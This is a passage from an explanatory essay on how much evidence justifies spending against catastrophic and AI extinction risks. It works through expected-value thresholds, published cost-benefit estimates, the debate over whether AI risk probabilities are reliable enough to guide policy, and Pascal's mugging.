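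Flyvbjerg thinks better methods aren't enough, because people can game any method when they profit from a biased answer. He wants investors to bear the risk of a wrong forecast, so that they examine it before investing, and he wants auditors or other independent bodies to check it. This can work for a railway, because it opens within a few years and people can then count its passengers. For forecasts of extinction, any penalty for being wrong has to come before the event. For example, forecasters could make dated predictions about the next year from the same model, and an outsider could choose which ones to grade.

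## How much evidence is enough to act on?

Whether to act on a forecast depends on how well supported it is, but also on how much effort or money the action takes and what it would achieve. A poorly supported forecast can still justify doing something. If a visitor thinks they smell gas, most people would check the boiler even if the visitor is probably wrong, because checking takes little effort. A well-supported forecast, on the other hand, may not justify doing anything yet. Astronomers are confident that the brightening Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable in about a billion years, but there is nothing useful to spend money on today.

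### The threshold

Suppose a disaster would cause a loss of L, and a measure costing C would lower its probability from p to q. The expected loss is p × L without the measure and q × L + C with it. The measure is worth taking if the second total is smaller, which means:

(p − q) × L > C

For LeClerc's students, salt removed the whole danger of icy roads, so q was zero and the rule gives their 20% threshold for salting.

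Precautions against a catastrophe usually remove only part of the risk, so we need to know how much a precaution would lower the probability, and a headline forecast doesn't include that. A commenter on Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* points out that forecasters who aren't very worried about AI may be assuming that governments will regulate it. If so, their low forecasts aren't an argument against regulation.

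In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the rule to a package of American measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters. Relying mainly on the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates, they estimate about a 1.85% chance that a catastrophe will kill at least 5 billion people in the next decade. They assume the package would lower this by 0.1 percentage points, saving about 181,500 American lives in expectation. US agencies value a life by what people pay to avoid small risks of death. At the Department of Transportation's lowest figure, $7 million per life, the lives saved are worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting by 7% a year for ten years.

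The package would cost less than $400 billion, so it passes. Given the same evidence about the danger, a measure that achieved the same reduction for $1 trillion would fail unless other countries shared the cost.

The reduction of 0.1 points is a judgment, and it amounts to about a twentieth of the risk they estimate. If we keep that share fixed and change the risk, the results are:

| Risk over the decade | Value of removing a twentieth of it | Measure costing $5 billion | $400 billion | $1 trillion |
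|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $3.2 trillion | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 2% | $646 billion | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| 0.2% | $65 billion | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| 0.02% | $6.5 billion | Pass | Fail | Fail |

The $5 billion measure is justified across a 500-fold range of risk, but the case for the $1 trillion measure depends heavily on whether the risk is 2% or 10%.

How well the measures work matters just as much. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones starts by assuming a 1% risk of extinction over ten years, half of which spending could remove. With his other assumptions, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year. It falls to zero if the risk is only 0.1%, or if spending could remove only a fifth as much of the 1% risk, because even the first dollar then buys too little safety. When Jones varied the inputs in 10 million simulations,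 the best level averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in a third of them. He chose the ranges himself, so we shouldn't read that third as a probability.

In Jones's main example, spending becomes worthwhile when the risk is roughly 0.3% a decade. If we spread the 2022 tournament's median forecasts evenly over the rest of the century, the experts' 3% is about 0.4% a decade and the superforecasters' 0.38% is about 0.05%. On these assumptions, some spending is justified at the experts' median but not at the superforecasters'.

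Growiec and Prettner reach a stronger conclusion in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). They calculate that even on very low estimates of the risk from AI, society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid it. But that figure is for spending that removes the risk completely, and nobody knows how to do that.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against using the numbers

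All these calculations need a probability. In October 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor reposted *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, with a preface saying that the estimates are no more rigorous than in 2024. They want policymakers to understand that these estimates don't come from a validated method. They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel.

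In their view, a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with past cases, a theory or personal judgment. They think past cases can't justify a probability of extinction by AI because it has no suitable reference class. A good theory can make up for missing cases, as physics does for asteroid impacts, but there is no such theory for AI. They think brain-based estimates like Cotra's rest on weak assumptions, and these estimates don't address whether people would lose control of the AI.

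The remaining basis for a forecast is judgment, and people's judgments differ enormously. In the tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by AI at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave numbers too close to zero to see on a graph. Narayanan and Kapoor put the gap at a factor of 100 or more. The forecasters' written reasons were mostly speculation, for example that AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster, or might look for resources in space and leave people alone. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't use track records to decide whom to believe, citing the thought experiment about forecasters F and G.

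Narayanan and Kapoor's political argument is that a democratic government has to give people reasons they can examine, especially when it limits their freedom. Suppose a government bans companies from releasing AI models that anyone can download and modify. The people who lose from the ban can fairly ask why, and "experts say 10%" is not an adequate answer if the experts can't explain the 10%. Since high estimates are being used to argue for restrictions, they put the burden of proof on the people who offer those estimates.

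This is a strong argument against basing a costly or coercive policy on a survey median. It doesn't show that the risk is low, and it is weaker against cheap measures, for which a rough idea of the risk is enough. Narayanan and Kapoor go further than their argument allows when they say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. A reader objected in the comments that if nobody can estimate the risk reliably, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would increase it.

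### The case for stating a number

Hickman, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied in 2024 that everyone who takes a position on AI policy already has some view of the probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor call for policies that suit "a range of possible estimates" without giving the range, and they don't say how much restrictions would raise the risk. Critics can't check such claims without numbers. Words are a poor substitute because people interpret phrases such as "very unlikely" very differently.

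A decision implies an estimate even when officials refuse to give a number. A government that accepts Shulman and Thornley's valuation but rejects their $400 billion package is acting as if the package would lower the risk by less than about 0.06 percentage points. If officials had to state that figure, other people could dispute it.

One of Hickman's examples shows, perhaps unintentionally, that putting a number on a risk can reveal an inconsistency that the word "negligible" would hide. In the example, someone puts the chance of extinction by AI at one in a million. They also give a 1% chance to an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, and say that such an attack would raise their extinction estimate to one in a thousand. Their present estimate should therefore be at least 1% of one in a thousand, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the figure they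 gave.

Hickman also argues that a number can be useful when there is no obvious reference class. In December 2021, Metaculus forecasters gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. Their estimate rose to 45% by late January and 70% by February 11, while some commentators were still saying there would be no invasion. Russia invaded on February 24. This is one success, and forecasters could watch the troops gathering, so we can infer little from it about forecasts of extinction. But it shows how a changing probability can summarise confusing news.

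Hickman is right that stating a probability makes a forecaster easier to hold to account, but a probability alone doesn't give citizens the reasons that Narayanan and Kapoor ask for. Forecasters can give both, and Narayanan and Kapoor want forecasts to come with an explanation of the process and the evidence.

### The cost of waiting

Uncertainty alone doesn't favour doing nothing. The Rio Declaration of 1992, a statement of principles on the environment, holds that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against irreversible damage. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies this to AI and cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who supports a large margin of safety when a catastrophe is possible and nobody can calculate its probability. It also cites John McGinnis, who thinks the case against regulating AI for existential risk now is overwhelming, because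 regulation would delay great benefits. Those lost benefits belong in C, and they may be much larger than the money a government spends.

Direct evidence may not arrive until the harm occurs. Whether to wait for better indirect evidence depends on how much we would lose by delaying. Suppose a disaster would cost $100 trillion and a $1 trillion measure would halve its probability. We give a 30% chance to a grim view, on which the risk is 10%, and a 70% chance to a mild view, on which it is 0.1%. The measure is worth $5 trillion on the grim view and $0.05 trillion on the mild one, or about $1.5 trillion on average. After subtracting the measure's cost, acting now has an expected gain of about $0.5 trillion.

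If we could learn from a study which view is right, we would pay for the measure only if the grim view was correct. The expected gain from waiting for the study would then be 0.3 × ($5 trillion − $1 trillion), or $1.2 trillion, so it would be better to wait. But if the delay halved what the measure could achieve, that gain would fall to 0.3 × ($2.5 trillion − $1 trillion), or $0.45 trillion, and it would be slightly better to act now. If the disaster might come before the study ended, waiting would be worth even less.

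### Pascal's mugging

Under this threshold, the larger the loss L, the smaller the reduction in probability needed to justify a given cost. This is dangerous because someone with no evidence can demand resources by describing a big enough disaster.

The AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem in *Pascal's Mugging*, after Pascal's wager, which holds that even a tiny chance of infinite happiness is reason enough to believe in God. He argued that finite stakes can raise the same problem, because a short sentence can describe a reward large enough to outweigh any reasonable doubt about it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned this into a story, which Russell (2022) continues in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*. A man in a dark alley claims magical powers and offers Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days of happy life for his wallet. If Pascal gives the claim a one in ten quadrillion chance of being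 true, the offer is worth 100 happy days on average. If Pascal is more sceptical, the man can offer more. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* gives a version in which a stranger asks for a drink and relies on realistic claims about the long-term future instead of magic.

Real appeals can come uncomfortably close to this. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers says he doesn't know how worried to be, but he supports a new institute for mathematicians who want to work on AI safety. He reasons that reducing the chance of extinction by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives in expectation. This is correct if the chance falls by 0.1 percentage points. If a 10% risk falls by 0.1% of its value, the expected number is about 820,000. Even a fall of one in 100 million would save about 80 lives in expectation, but no data could show whether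 an institute had lowered the risk by that much or raised it by the same amount.

One response is that the label "Pascal's mugging" often doesn't fit. The reference entry *Pascal's mugging* notes that the problem requires tiny probabilities as well as high stakes, and few people in the AI debate would call a 10% chance of catastrophe tiny. The chance that one person's work prevents a catastrophe may be tiny, but so is the chance that one vote decides an election, and most people don't think voters are being fooled. The comparison is fair when we understand how the small contributions add up, as we do with votes, but we often lack that understanding for research on a poorly understood danger.

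Another response is to discount estimates that have little support. The charity evaluator GiveWell argued for this in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). Suppose that precautions of a certain kind save an average of one life per million dollars, with a standard deviation of 1. A careful trial of one of them gives an estimate of three, also with a standard deviation of 1. If everything follows a bell curve, weighting the average and the trial by their precision, as the climate scientists did, gives two lives. For another precaution, a rough calculation gives 1,000 lives, but with a standard deviation of 1,000. Combining that with the average gives 1.001 lives, so the first precaution is the better choice despite its much lower estimate.

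The discount is this severe only because a bell curve makes an effect of 1,000 practically impossible from the start. If a few precautions save a thousand times as many lives as the average one, the distribution has a fat tail and the discount should be much smaller. Russell considers a related remedy, in which Pascal allows for mistakes in his own estimates of an offer's value. This protects him from some muggings but not all.

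Limiting the stakes seems more reliable for governments. Some longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, count the loss of all future generations as part of the harm of extinction. Shulman and Thornley warn that a government that did this would have to demand extreme sacrifices from people today for minuscule reductions in risk, and voters would not accept it. They therefore count only what people now alive would pay for their own safety. Valued at $7 million each, the lives of 330 million Americans are worth about $2,300 trillion. However vivid the forecast, a one-in-a-billion reduction in the chance of extinction is then worth about $2.3 million to the United States.

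### Measures worth taking either way

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments adopt policies that would help even if the risk from AI were negligible. The reader who questioned their confidence adds that the policies should also help if the risk is high.

Preparing for pandemics meets both conditions. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that Covid cost the United States $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic part of their package would cost. Pandemics as bad as Covid have occurred about once a century, so that reduction would remove about a fifth of the risk. The argument relies on an observed frequency and requires no forecast of extinction.

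Narayanan and Kapoor agree that society spends far too little on such dangers. In *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, a follow-up to their repost, they cite a 2019 report that estimated adequate preparation would cost $1 to $2 per person per year in most countries. They accept expected-value calculations for biological risks but reject them for extinction by AI. They also worry about cascading failures that could take down most of the internet, and say security experts hardly study them.

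The two sides also agree on several AI policies. In their joint essay in Asterisk, Narayanan, Kapoor and the AI 2027 group support independent safety audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They want developers to disclose their safety measures, and they oppose giving today's AI systems autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons. Breakthrough Journal's sceptical writers likewise expect the necessary measures to be more ordinary than either side suggests.

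They still disagree about expensive measures, especially restrictions on AI development. Another commenter on Hanania's article thought that policy should be much the same whether the chance of extinction is 2% or 17%. That is true of audits, which are cheap enough to justify at either figure, but not of a measure like the $1 trillion one in the table, which is worth its cost only if the risk is above about 3%.

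For measures like that, better evidence could help a lot. Both sides in the joint essay are working together on metrics that would show early on whether AI is following the fast path or the gradual one. They also support audits and disclosures that would supply some of the data, so a government could start with those and decide about costlier measures as results came in.
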